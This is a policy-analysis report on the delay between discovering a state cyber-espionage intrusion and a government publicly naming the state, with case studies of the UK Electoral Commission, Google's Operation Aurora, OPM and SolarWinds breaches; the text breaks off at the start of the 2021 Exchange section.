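# How long governments take to name the state behind a major cyber-espionage intrusion

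## When does the clock start, and what counts as naming a state?

Attribution means working out who was behind a cyber intrusion. In espionage cases, where hackers break into a network to copy its data, the culprit is often a foreign state, and the victim's government then has to choose whether to say so. Specialists long thought attribution nearly impossible because hackers can disguise where they work from. Methods have since improved, and governments now accuse each other by name fairly often. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023), a study for a German think tank, counted 164 such accusations by four countries between May 2014 and May 2023: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan.

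Many of these accusations come months or years after somebody first noticed the hackers. The delay matters to anyone who hopes to respond to a theft while a response can still change something, whether the hackers took a voter register or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever copies them run it). But two people can disagree by a factor of four about the delay in the same case because they start counting on different days.

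An espionage case has five moments to distinguish. The intrusion begins when the hackers first get in. Discovery is the day the victim, a security firm or an agency first recognises the intrusion. Disclosure is the day the public learns of it, whether or not anyone names a culprit. The fourth moment is when investigators privately conclude which state was responsible, and the fifth is when a government names that state on the record. The order can vary. Investigators may know the culprit before the public knows of any break-in, and a government can disclose an intrusion and blame a state for it in one announcement.

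In this report, "attribution lag" means the time from an intrusion's discovery to the first public attribution by any government, unless another start or end point is given. Discovery is the fairest start for judging governments, since they can't attribute an intrusion that nobody has noticed. The time between entry and discovery reflects how well the hackers hid and how poorly the victim searched for them. It still matters for the damage, and some researchers include it. For example, the average attribution time in the *Glossary* of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) runs from the year in which an incident started.

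### What counts as public attribution

Rupp and Paulus define official public political attribution as a government body's "public disclosure of information tying cyber operations to another state through official channels". The accusation has to identify a particular state. They sort the official channels into four kinds.

The most familiar way to name a state is a political statement by a minister or ministry, such as the UK government's *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*, issued on 25 March 2024. Cyber agencies can also name a state in a technical advisory, a document that tells network defenders what to look for. In August 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) and agencies from twelve other countries co-signed an advisory on hacking by Chinese state actors that named three Chinese technology companies.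 Prosecutors can name a state in an indictment, as the US Department of Justice did in 2014 when it charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on American companies and a labour organisation. A finance or foreign ministry can do so in a sanctions listing, where the stated grounds for freezing someone's assets include the claim that the person hacked on behalf of a state.

Governments often use several channels together. On the day of the British statement in March 2024, the UK also imposed sanctions and the United States announced charges, according to DW's *US, UK accuse China-linked hackers of spy campaign* (2024). Rupp and Paulus count coordinated announcements like these but exclude later ones that only confirm an earlier accusation, such as the German arrest warrant that followed the 2015 hack of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. The same rule suits a measurement of delay,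 so the clock stops at the first official accusation.

Governments keep much of their attribution private. They can summon an ambassador, deliver a démarche (a formal diplomatic protest) or expel diplomats without telling anyone else why. Rupp and Paulus think the public cases are probably a small part of the total, so any average lag describes only the cases in which a government eventually named a state publicly.

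Two other kinds of accusation reach the public but do not count. In unofficial attribution, a government's view of the culprit comes out through leaks or unnamed officials. In 2019, Reuters cited five unnamed people in reporting that Australia had concluded China was behind a hack of its parliament and political parties. The government had not made the accusation publicly and could decline to defend it. Corporate attribution is a public accusation by a company, such as Microsoft's 2023 finding that Iran was responsible for attacks on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. A company sometimes knows more about an intrusion than a government does, but it cannot commit a state to an accusation or to the diplomatic dispute that follows. Some governments may prefer to let companies accuse on their behalf, which is one reason Rupp and Paulus count only accusations made through official channels.

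Technical attribution links an intrusion to a hacking group through its malware, infrastructure and working habits. Researchers at EuRepoC point out that this may not identify the party responsible, for example when someone has hired the hackers. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, divides the whole attribution process into "sense-making" and "meaning-making". Sense-making is establishing what happened, largely through intelligence work that builds on forensic data. Meaning-making is telling the world, in order to shape how others interpret the intrusion. On this view, a government that has finished sense-making still has to make a separate political choice about whether to go public, which takes additional time.

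### The lag as a sum

The attribution lag can be written as a sum of four parts:

attribution lag = disclosure delay + investigation time + decision time + coordination time

Disclosure delay runs from the discovery of the intrusion to the day the public learns of it. Investigation time is how much longer investigators then need to reach a private conclusion about which state was responsible. Decision time runs from that conclusion to the government's decision to announce it, and coordination time runs from that decision to the announcement, while allies prepare to join in. Because these activities overlap in real cases, each part must count only the time it adds after the earlier parts end, or the sum will count some time twice. For example, if investigators have already identified the state by the day of disclosure, investigation time is zero, even if they spent months on it beforehand.

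The information Rupp and Paulus could find on national procedures gives some idea of what happens in the later parts. In Germany, any of the ministries involved can start the process. Intelligence agencies and the national cybersecurity agency collect technical information while the Foreign Office consults allied states. The Foreign Office then proposes whether and how to respond, and all the ministries involved have to agree. In the United States, the Cyber Response Group, which is chaired from the White House and draws on more than a dozen departments and agencies, works out options and sends recommendations to a committee of deputies, who may pass the matter higher. Australia's former cyber ambassador, Tobias Feakin, told a parliamentary committee that his government gathers intelligence from its Five Eyes partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand) and other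 like-minded countries, and tries to build a case as close as possible to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The German procedure shows why the parts are hard to separate, since talks with allies begin before the government has decided to accuse anyone.

### One breach, several clocks

The dates of the UK Electoral Commission hack are unusually well documented. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated the breach and reprimanded the Commission, which oversees British elections, for poor security. According to the ICO's *Reprimand*, an intruder got into the Commission's email server on 24 August 2021 through a chain of three known flaws in Microsoft Exchange. Microsoft had released fixes that April and May, but the Commission had not installed them. The intruder left a web shell, a small program that allows remote control of a server, and came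 back to it as late as August 2022. The server gave access to the names and home addresses of about 40 million people.

The Electoral Commission says it discovered the cyber-attack in October 2022. West Northamptonshire Council's *Electoral Commission subject to cyber-attack* (2023) records that the council learned of it at the same time as the public, on 8 August 2023. The British government blamed "a Chinese state-affiliated entity" on 25 March 2024.

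| Where the clock starts | Date | Time until 25 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers enter the server | 24 August 2021 | 31 months |
| Commission discovers the intrusion | October 2022 | 17 months |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 8 August 2023 | just over 7 months |

All three figures are correct, and which one people cite depends on their complaint. Hansard (2024), the official record of the UK Parliament, records several MPs telling the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, that the attacks were about three years old. One asked whether the House would be hearing in 2027 about an attack already under way. Dowden replied that acknowledging an attack, as the Commission had done the previous August, is different from attributing it, which takes longer. The MPs were counting from entry, but this report counts from discovery, which makes the lag 17 months.

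Even the discovery date depends on a judgement about how much the victim understood. On 28 October 2021, a year before the recognised discovery, an employee reported that the server was sending out spam. A scan found malware, and staff shut the server down, cleaned it and told the NCSC. The agency thought the incident resembled activity that Microsoft had described that March, and strongly recommended a wider investigation by an accredited firm. The Commission considered the incident isolated and was about to move its systems to the cloud, so it did little more to the old servers. Counting from the employee's report gives a lag of almost 29 months. October 2022 is the better date because the Commission did not realise until then that an intruder had lasting access.

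The date of entry is also uncertain. The ICO identified three separate clusters of activity on the Commission's systems, at least two of them the work of different intruders. The ICO's *The Electoral Commission* (2024), the notice accompanying its reprimand, dates the access from 24 August 2021 to 27 October 2022, but the British government dated the Chinese compromise from "late 2021" and has not said which cluster it meant. If it meant the intruder who arrived on 3 October 2021, the longest figure in the table drops to just under 30 months. The reprimand does not resolve this, because it still refers to "unknown" actors even though it is dated 9 May 2024, more than six weeks after ministers had blamed China.

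The Electoral Commission disclosed the breach between nine and ten months after discovering it, a delay that made up more than half of the total. In remarks quoted by Cyber Daily, the Commission's chair, John Pullinger, defended the delay on the grounds that announcing a weakness before closing it invites further attacks. The Commission says it spent the time removing the intruder and improving its defences. Its chief executive still apologised for the breach, and Computing's *Electoral Commission apologises for data breach affecting millions of voters* counted the reasons for the delay among the significant gaps in the story.

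The remaining seven and a half months have to cover everything else. Dowden told MPs that the time had gone on "extensive work by our intelligence agencies", on "fine judgments" and on work with allies. These closely match investigation, decision and coordination, but he didn't say when any of them ended. The foreign secretary, Lord Cameron, said that he had raised the matter with his Chinese counterpart, but not when. This is normal. Victims publish the date of discovery, sometimes because a regulator makes them, and accusations are public, but the dates when analysts became confident and ministers decided stay classified. An outsider can usually measure the whole lag and perhaps the disclosure delay, but can only guess at how the rest divides.

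Leaks are a poor way to fill that gap, as the Electoral Commission case shows. Within days of the disclosure, Forrest, a political correspondent at The Independent, relayed reports in The Times and The Telegraph that British intelligence had found evidence linking the attack to Russians. Former heads of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and of MI6 said that Russia would be at or near the top of their lists of suspects. The Times added, as quoted in The Week's *Russia blamed for cyberattack that exposed UK voters’ data*, that there was no evidence so far of links to the Kremlin. Counting those reports as the naming would have given a lag of ten months and the wrong country, at least by the government's later account. Dowden alluded to them in March 2024 when he said that the finding about China was "contrary to some speculation at the time". There was more than one intruder in the server,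 so the early reports may have had some basis, but no public document connects either country to a particular cluster.

### Borderline endings

Official statements are often too vague to fit the definition neatly. After the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, an official called China the "leading suspect". This named a state on the record, but it expressed suspicion without saying that China was responsible, so the attribution clock kept running. A hedged statement can still count as attribution. The British government judged it "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had compromised the Electoral Commission, and this counts because it was the considered assessment of the government as a whole. A flat accusation by a single official can count for less. Rupp and Paulus give the example of a US deputy energy secretary who blamed Russia for the 2015 attack on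 Ukraine's power grid, after which other parts of the US government said that the evidence was not airtight and that Washington was not yet ready to attribute the attack. If a government never goes further than a remark like this, it makes sense to record the remark's date separately and leave the attribution open.

A government may also name a hacking group and leave out the state. Security researchers call such groups "advanced persistent threats", or APTs. Because states typically control them, Rupp and Paulus accept that naming only the group may amount to a political attribution. It seems safer to count the group's name only if the government has already tied that group to a state. Britain publicly linked APT31 to China's Ministry of State Security in 2021, so a later British statement blaming APT31 counts as naming China even if it doesn't mention the country. Naming a group with no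 such history is only technical attribution. Blaming a state without identifying it does not count either. Scott Morrison, as Australia's prime minister, blamed a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor" but would not say which state, and Rupp and Paulus leave his statement out of their count.

In March 2024, British ministers described two campaigns at once, the Electoral Commission breach and a separate attempt by APT31 to spy on members of parliament. The sanctions, on a Wuhan company and two individuals, concerned APT31, and the government did not accuse any of those sanctioned of breaking into the Commission. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in RUSI's *Western governments struggle to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024), said that the government had "conflated two separate issues". Ministers therefore named China as the state behind the Commission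 breach but did not name a ministry, company or person. That is enough to stop the clock if the definition requires only a state.

The hardest wording to classify is that an attack came "from the territory of" a country. Taken literally, this means only that the attack originated there, and criminals operate from every large country. International law treats the acts of private hackers as a state's own when the hackers depend on it completely or act under its instruction, direction or control, and a government using the phrase asserts none of these. Diplomats choose it because it lets them implicate another government without alleging that it ordered the attack, though that government usually understands it as an accusation anyway. The phrase ends the lag under a loose definition of naming a state but not under a strict one. Under the loose definition, if one ally uses the phrase on the same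 day that another plainly blames the state, both have attributed the attack that day, but with different degrees of commitment.

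## How long did it take after the Google and OPM breaches?

Google noticed intruders in its corporate network in mid-December 2009 and announced the break-in about four weeks later. More than sixteen years later, the US government does not appear to have said on the record that the Chinese state was responsible. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found that hackers had taken the records of some 22 million people. Unnamed officials blamed China within weeks, but no senior official did so openly for almost three and a half years.

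The United States showed that it could accuse China in May 2014, between the two cases, when it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. American officials said OPM was different because stealing commercial secrets breaks the rules, while stealing government data is normal espionage. That explanation fits the OPM case well but the Google case poorly, since Google is a private company.

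### Google and Operation Aurora

Google disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He wrote that an attack "originating from China" had resulted in stolen intellectual property, and that the hackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google had evidence that a main aim was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers seemed to have reached only two accounts, and to have seen subject lines and account details but no message text. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora.

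The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) noted in *Chinese official calls Chinese internet open in response to Google* that Google did not say the Chinese government was responsible. Many readers still took Drummond's post as an accusation against Beijing because he also announced in it that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant leaving the country.

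American officials were just as careful. According to Nextgov's *Clinton queries China about Google's cyberattack allegations* (2010), Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said on the day of the disclosure that Google's allegations raised "very serious concerns and questions". She asked the Chinese government for an explanation and promised further comment "as the facts become clear". A White House spokesman left the accusation to Google, referring to the intrusion "that Google attributes to China" in a press report hosted by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

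In a speech on internet freedom on 21 January, Clinton asked the Chinese authorities for a "thorough review" of the intrusions with transparent results, according to the text published by The Black Vault (2015), an online archive of government documents. She avoided mentioning China for much of the speech, according to MIT Technology Review's *Clinton pressures China over Google attack*. Beijing rejected her call almost at once, as Mark reported in *China to Clinton* (2010). Neither of Clinton's statements counts as naming China as the state responsible, because asking a government to investigate an intrusion leaves open the possibility that somebody else did it.

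On 26 January, two weeks after the disclosure, the US embassy in Beijing sent Washington a much more specific account in a secret cable. The cable, *Google Update* (2010), passed on the claim of a "well-placed contact" that the Chinese government had coordinated the intrusions, with direction from the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top ruling body. A fuller copy, reposted as *US embassy cables* (2010), adds that the coordination came from the State Council Information Office, which helps to run censorship and propaganda. The contact called the operation "one hundred percent" political and unrelated to removing Google as a competitor to Chinese search engines.

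The public learned of the cable ten months later, when WikiLeaks released it. Weintraub (2010) reported the claim in *Wikileaks* on 28 November, about eleven and a half months after Google discovered the intrusion.

The cable is weak evidence that Washington had identified the culprit by January 2010. It records what one person told a diplomat, and embassies forward many claims that nobody has checked. New York Times reporters later reached the contact, who denied making the claim. In their article, which NDTV republished as *Cables discuss vast hacking by a China that fears the web*, the contact said that Li Changchun, the Politburo member in charge of propaganda, had led a campaign against Google's business in China but, as far as the contact knew, had no role in the hacking. The American government may have identified the culprit and kept quiet, or it may never have reached a firm conclusion.

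The nearest thing to an official accusation came in November 2011, when the National Counterintelligence Executive, the official who led American efforts against foreign spying, published a report on economic espionage. ABC News' *US Official Singles Out China, Russia on Cyber-Spying* (2011) quotes its description of "Chinese actors" as the world's "most active and persistent perpetrators". On the Google intrusions, the report cited the internet company VeriSign, which had identified the Chinese government as their sponsor in January 2010, according to DWW's *US agency identifies China and Russia as primary cyberespionage threats*. The report was blunter than usual. Until then, The New York Times reported, officials had mostly said that culprits were hard to pinpoint and that specific complaints were best raised in private.

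The 2011 report probably shouldn't count as an attribution, because "Chinese actors" could include private thieves and repeating a company's finding doesn't make it the government's own. If it did count, the lag would be nearly 23 months. No later on-record American statement blaming the Chinese state for Aurora has turned up, although Washington's many reports on Chinese trade and hacking could contain one. Without one, the lag is open-ended. Leaving the case out of an average for that reason would make governments look faster than they are.

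### The Office of Personnel Management

The OPM hackers got into two systems. One held personnel records, including Social Security numbers and performance reviews. The other held the files of people who had applied for security clearances, with their fingerprints, health and financial histories, and the names of relatives and friends. The number of people in the clearance files is usually put at about 21.5 million. The personnel files covered 4.2 million, but most of them were also in the clearance files, so press accounts give a total of about 22 million.

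A timeline by Krebs on Security (2015), a security journalist's blog, lists an earlier breach of OPM dating back to March 2014. OPM was investigating it that July, and the authorities traced it to China.

By the standard chronology, OPM discovered the larger theft in April 2015 and announced it five to nine weeks later, on 4 June. Newspapers quoted unnamed officials blaming China the same day. (A wire story in The Himalayan Times, *US unlikely to blame China publicly over OPM data breach* (2015), refers to a breach "disclosed in April", which probably confuses disclosure with discovery.) James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, made the "leading suspect" remark on 25 June, three weeks after the announcement.

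Investigators had done most of their work by then. The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had used forensic information from the government to trace the OPM breach to hackers "affiliated with the Chinese government". In early July Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that "we have a pretty good case as to who's responsible". But he would not name China, because he thought that decision belonged to the administration. GBH's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015), which carried his remarks, also quoted Dan Altman, a China-watcher at New York University, who was less sure that Beijing deserved all the blame. China often leaves its cyberspying to contractors, which makes it harder to tell who ordered an attack.

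In July, the administration decided not to publicly blame China. *U.S. decides against publicly blaming China for data hack* (Nakashima, 2015) reported the decision in The Washington Post on the 21st, 47 days after the disclosure. A senior official told the newspaper that the government had "chosen not to make any official assertions about attribution at this point". Other officials said privately that the forensic evidence left little doubt.

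US officials worried mainly that a public case would reveal how they knew who was responsible. *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, SBS's republication of the full Post article, says the American evidence probably included intercepted communications of officials overseas as well as technical traces. The White House would not describe, even in broad terms, how it had reached its conclusion. One official said any benefit of attribution was not worth the possible loss of intelligence collection. Lisa Monaco, an adviser to President Obama, had said publicly the month before that naming an attacker required a "policy judgment" about what the accusation would reveal.

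Officials also saw the theft as ordinary espionage. Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said that he did not blame the Chinese at all and would have done the same "in a heartbeat". Clapper expressed grudging admiration for the operation. Criminal charges also seemed unwise. One security official asked whether China would start to indict people at the NSA if the United States indicted Chinese intelligence officers for this kind of spying.

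Negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, in which China was taking part, may also have delayed an accusation. The administration was finishing them when it revealed the full scale of the loss on 9 July 2015, and the Daily Beast's sources said that this complicated the decision about when to accuse Beijing. The negotiations can explain a delay of a few weeks, but not one of three years.

Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, thought the policy was a mistake. He told the Post that it let foreign governments spy online on a far larger scale than in the Cold War and with fewer consequences, because nobody would go to jail or be expelled. Reuters' *US unlikely to blame China publicly over OPM data breach* (2015) quoted Senator Susan Collins, who saw deterrent value in "showing that you know who the adversary is". Officials replied that they could still punish China without accusing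 it, by imposing sanctions on other stated grounds and telling Beijing privately that OPM was part of the reason. The Post pointed out that the administration would struggle to justify such penalties to anyone else.

By this point the Chinese government and newspaper readers knew that Washington suspected China, but the administration would not release its evidence or publicly defend the accusation. Beijing dismissed the speculation as neither "responsible nor scientific", and had no official case to rebut. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, quotes that reply but says that the United States "blamed China" in 2015. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015) likewise says that "US authorities" blamed China. A dataset compiled from such statements would give OPM a lag of weeks. The DW article also relays a report that the CIA pulled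 officers out of the US embassy in Beijing after the theft, so the government was apparently acting on a conclusion that it would not state.

The United States named China in passing on 20 September 2018, when John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, briefed reporters on a new National Cyber Strategy. A reporter asked whether more aggressive cyber operations might threaten Americans' privacy. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing on the National Cyber Strategy* (2018), Bolton answered that the real threat to privacy was foreign hackers. He cited "the hacking of the Office of Personnel Management by China", after which, he said, millions of records, including his own, had ended up in Beijing.

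Bolton was speaking on the record for the White House at a briefing on cyber policy, and he did not hedge, though he presented no evidence and announced no penalty. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that he had blamed China for the breach, and no colleague seems to have contradicted him. His remark is enough to count as naming China, about 41 months after the breach was discovered and 39 and a half months after it was disclosed.

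| | Google | OPM |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | mid-December 2009 | April 2015 |
| Disclosure | 12 January 2010 (about 4 weeks) | 4 June 2015 (5 to 9 weeks) |
| Unofficial attribution | 28 November 2010, by leaked cable (about 11½ months) | 4 June 2015, by unnamed officials (5 to 9 weeks) |
| Closest official statement short of blame | November 2011 (nearly 23 months) | 25 June 2015 (8 to 12 weeks) |
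| First public attribution | none found | 20 September 2018 (about 41 months) |

*Times in brackets run from discovery.*

Investigation took up very little of the OPM lag. Officials were confident by 21 July 2015 at the latest, so at least 38 of the 41 months came after that. These months count as decision time in the sum set out earlier, but the label is slightly misleading, because the administration decided within weeks to say nothing and a different administration later abandoned that position. Coordination added no time, because Bolton spoke for the United States alone.

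### Does the kind of victim explain the difference?

In the May 2014 indictment, prosecutors accused the officers of hacking US Steel, Westinghouse and other victims for commercial advantage. According to Rupp and Paulus, the indictment was the first time the Justice Department had publicly attributed a cyber operation to another state. John Carlin, an assistant attorney general, said that month that the United States does not take information from foreign companies to give to its own.

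The American rule therefore depends on what the thief does with the information. According to an analyst cited in EastWest Institute's *How the U.S. Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace*, Washington's definition of economic espionage allows a government to spy on a foreign company for strategic purposes as long as it does not pass the results to its own firms. The sanctions order that Obama signed in April 2015 similarly covered, among other things, the theft of trade secrets and the theft of Americans' personal data for profit. If a foreign intelligence service took the OPM files to identify or recruit spies, the theft would not obviously fall into either category.

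In the EastWest Institute's view, American silence about OPM made the rule against commercial theft more credible. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had allowed China to accuse Washington of double standards. By not denouncing an operation it would gladly have carried out itself, the United States could show that it objected only to commercial theft, the subject of the understanding the two governments reached in September 2015.

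Other cases from the period support the distinction. In 2014 American officials discovered an attempt to hack unclassified networks at the White House and the State Department and traced it to hackers associated with the Russian government, but they had still not said so publicly when the Post described the case in July 2015. The public learned of a 2008 intrusion, code-named Byzantine Candor, only from the leaked embassy cables. Hackers linked to the Chinese military had taken more than 50 megabytes of email from an American agency, along with a complete list of its user names and passwords. By contrast, Obama quickly blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, though officials justified this by the destructive and coercive nature of the attack, not by the fact that the victim was a company.

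The United States never formally blamed China for the Google breach, even though Google is a private company and lost intellectual property, including source code according to The New York Times. A simple explanation is that in January 2010 the Justice Department was still four years away from its first public attribution, and officials preferred to complain about particular intrusions in private. A less convincing explanation is that the hackers were really after dissidents, which would make the operation political. The embassy's contact said as much, though that may not be strong evidence. The same campaign targeted at least twenty other companies, and the hunt for activists' email hardly explains an interest in chemical firms or in Google's source code.

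*The Bullshit Excuses for Not Retaliating for OPM* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, disputes that the 2014 indictment shows a split between commercial and political spying. It argues that if prosecutors had wanted a clear example of economic espionage, they could have chosen targets such as the team developing the F-35 fighter. It suggests they probably picked the companies they did because they could separate those victims, and the evidence about them, from more sensitive matters.

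Some of the evidence was already public. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant had tied a hacking group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese military and, as Grindal and colleagues recount, matched the online alias "ugly gorilla" to Wang Dong, one of the five officers charged fifteen months later. Prosecutors may have been able to name him without revealing much that China did not know. The gap also shows that commercial victims did not get a fast attribution. The true lag was longer, since it began when each company found its intruders.

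The risk of revealing evidence explains these cases at least as well as the kind of victim does. Officials gave it as their first reason for not publicly naming the state behind the OPM breach. It may also apply to the Google breach. Google publicly traced the intrusion to China but did not publicly blame the Chinese state, and proving that link might have required sources like the embassy's contact. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government investigating a theft from its own agencies is likely to rely heavily on its own intelligence.

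US policy on naming foreign hackers changed between 2015, when the government stayed silent about who had breached OPM, and 2018, when Bolton blamed China. The victim was the same and Bolton revealed no evidence, so neither factor explains why the silence ended. The strategy he was presenting included a promise to "attribute unacceptable behavior in cyberspace", and he listed public blame among the administration's achievements. Officials in 2015 had feared exposing their sources, but Bolton accused China in a single sentence without saying how anyone knew, which casts some doubt on that fear. The Obama administration could have done the same, although China would have demanded proof, and the sources may have mattered less by 2018.

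## How long did it take after SolarWinds and the 2021 Exchange attacks?

Two years after Bolton's briefing, the US government faced two very large espionage campaigns within three months. Twenty-three days after the public learned that hackers had reached thousands of networks through software made by SolarWinds, American agencies said the hackers were probably Russian. The government named Russia's foreign intelligence service 100 days later, 123 days after the public learned of the intrusion. It named China's Ministry of State Security 139 days after Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange email servers. All of these delays were far shorter than the 41 months it took to name China for the OPM breach.

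### How the SolarWinds hack worked

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. The hackers tampered with Orion before SolarWinds sent it to customers. Specialists call this method a supply-chain compromise because it reaches customers through their supplier.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), a blog post by the security firm that discovered the campaign, explains how the malicious code worked. A summary with the same title from CNCF, a software foundation, adds how the code got into SolarWinds' Orion product. Malware on the computer that built Orion detected when the build tool started and inserted a backdoor. Between March and May 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly signed the infected updates with its digital certificate, which assures customers that software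 is genuine, then posted them on its website. Customers who installed the updates promptly, as security experts advise, gave the hackers access to their systems.

The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks. It then checked for antivirus and analysis tools and, if it found none, contacted the hackers through web addresses that encoded the name of the victim's network. FireEye thought this probably let the hackers choose which victims to pursue. About 18,000 customers received the backdoor, but the hackers went further into only a small fraction of their networks. By April 2021 the known total was nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021).

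### SolarWinds, from late November to 15 April

FireEye first found the hackers in its own network in late November 2020. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that an alert showed someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. The employee had not done so, so somebody else was using the account. More than 100 staff joined the investigation and compared what they found with traces from 17 years of earlier cases. Early on, they saw signs that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service.

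FireEye disclosed the break-in on 8 December. In its stock-market filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2020), it blamed "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities" but did not say which. The hackers had taken the tools that FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. Sebenius (2020), in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*, reported that the share price fell by up to 9.8%. By the next day, RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020) had reported suspicion of Russia.

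FireEye still did not know how the hackers had got in. After running out of other leads, its analysts took apart their copy of the SolarWinds software and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published their findings the next day. 13 December is the better date for disclosure because that announcement revealed the whole campaign, while the one on 8 December concerned only one company's network. FireEye again thought a state was responsible but did not name one. It called the hackers UNC2452, using the prefix it gives to activity it cannot yet match to a known group.

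On 16 December the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a joint group to coordinate the response, in a statement reprinted in Marañon's *Document* (2020). Without waiting for the group's conclusions, the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, and several members of Congress had publicly blamed Russia by early January, according to Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement*. Some outside experts already suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. But President Trump had suggested that China could be to blame, as noted in *Russia 'Likely' Behind SolarWinds Hack* (2021), a news agency report in The Moscow Times.

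It makes more sense to record Pompeo's accusation separately than to treat it as the end of the wait, because the president was pointing to a different country. There is some case for counting it, since Pompeo was more senior than Bolton, whose passing remark ended the wait in the OPM case. But nobody in the government seems to have contradicted Bolton.

The agencies gave their own view on 5 January 2021, 23 days after the disclosure. In CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), they blamed an advanced persistent threat actor, "likely Russian in origin", for most or all of the compromises discovered so far. They believed the hackers were gathering intelligence. They did not name a Russian agency or announce any penalty, and the FBI was still analysing the evidence "to determine further attribution". Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee,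 complained in *Statement of Sen. Warner on FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA Announcement* (2021) that it had taken over three weeks to issue even a "tentative attribution".

"Tentative" is a fair description because "Russian in origin" describes where the hackers came from and is not quite an accusation that the Russian state sent them, even if the references to an advanced persistent threat and to intelligence gathering strongly imply it. The word "likely" is not the reason, since the British government's "highly likely" was enough to count in the Electoral Commission case. The United States took about six weeks from FireEye's first sighting of the intruders to name Russia if the tentative statement counts, and about 20 weeks if only the plain accusation of 15 April does.

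That day the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) formally named the SVR as the perpetrator and said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that finding. Rupp and Paulus found that only a few of the accusations they studied gave a level of confidence or likelihood. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), an official introducing the announcement described the naming of the SVR as an update to the assessment of 5 January.

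The penalties came in the same announcement. The United States barred its financial institutions from buying new bonds directly from the Russian finance ministry, central bank and sovereign wealth fund. It also sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking, and expelled ten people from the Russian diplomatic mission in Washington. These measures responded to Russian interference in the 2020 election as well as to SolarWinds, though they are often described as punishment for SolarWinds. The sanctions on the technology companies were the most closely connected to the hack. Another 32 sanctions concerned only the election and other disinformation, and eight more, imposed with allies, concerned Crimea.

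### What took the extra hundred days?

The 5 January statement and the 15 April announcement are 100 days apart. In that time the government became more confident, identified the agency responsible and prepared penalties, but it has not published how long each of these took.

Some of the delay was probably due to the investigation, which the FBI had said was unfinished. The presidency also changed hands during this period. Biden took office on 20 January, and officials said that in his first conversation with Vladimir Putin, soon afterwards, he raised "a number of harmful foreign activities" and said the United States would respond. If SolarWinds was among those activities, the new administration was confident enough to confront Russia privately well before it did so publicly. The remaining weeks would then count as decision time, including the time spent writing a new sanctions order. The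 administration could have named the SVR first and announced the sanctions later, but it chose to do both at once.

The technical evidence alone may not have been enough to identify the SVR. The hackers used separate infrastructure for many of their intrusions, connected from internet addresses in the victim's own country and removed their tools afterwards. One of their programs shared no code with any malware FireEye had seen before. FireEye did not merge UNC2452 with APT29, the usual name for the SVR's hackers, until May 2022, more than a year after the White House named the SVR. The government presumably had intelligence that the company lacked, although FireEye may also have had a higher standard for merging two groups.

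The reasoning that officials gave after the OPM breach might also have led the government to keep quiet about SolarWinds. The agencies had described the campaign as intelligence gathering, and the hackers had spied on government departments, as American hackers do abroad. On the April press call, a reporter asked why the campaign deserved such a response when the United States and its allies also carry out cyber espionage. An official replied that the compromise had let the SVR "spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems". The fact sheet added that the mostly private victims had to bear unusually high cleanup costs.

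The administration was therefore objecting to the method and scale of the operation more than to the spying. This differs from OPM, where the hackers did not put a backdoor into thousands of unrelated networks. It is also a broader and more convenient rule than the one against commercial theft, because almost any large intrusion could let the hackers disrupt something. The agencies had not accused Russia of disrupting anything.

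### Exchange, from early January to 19 July

Exchange is Microsoft's email server software, which many organisations run on their own machines. In early January 2021, the Taiwanese security firm DevCore reported flaws in it to Microsoft. Hackers were exploiting them at about the same time. According to The Washington Times (2021), the security firm Volexity estimated that the attacks began "as early as January 6".

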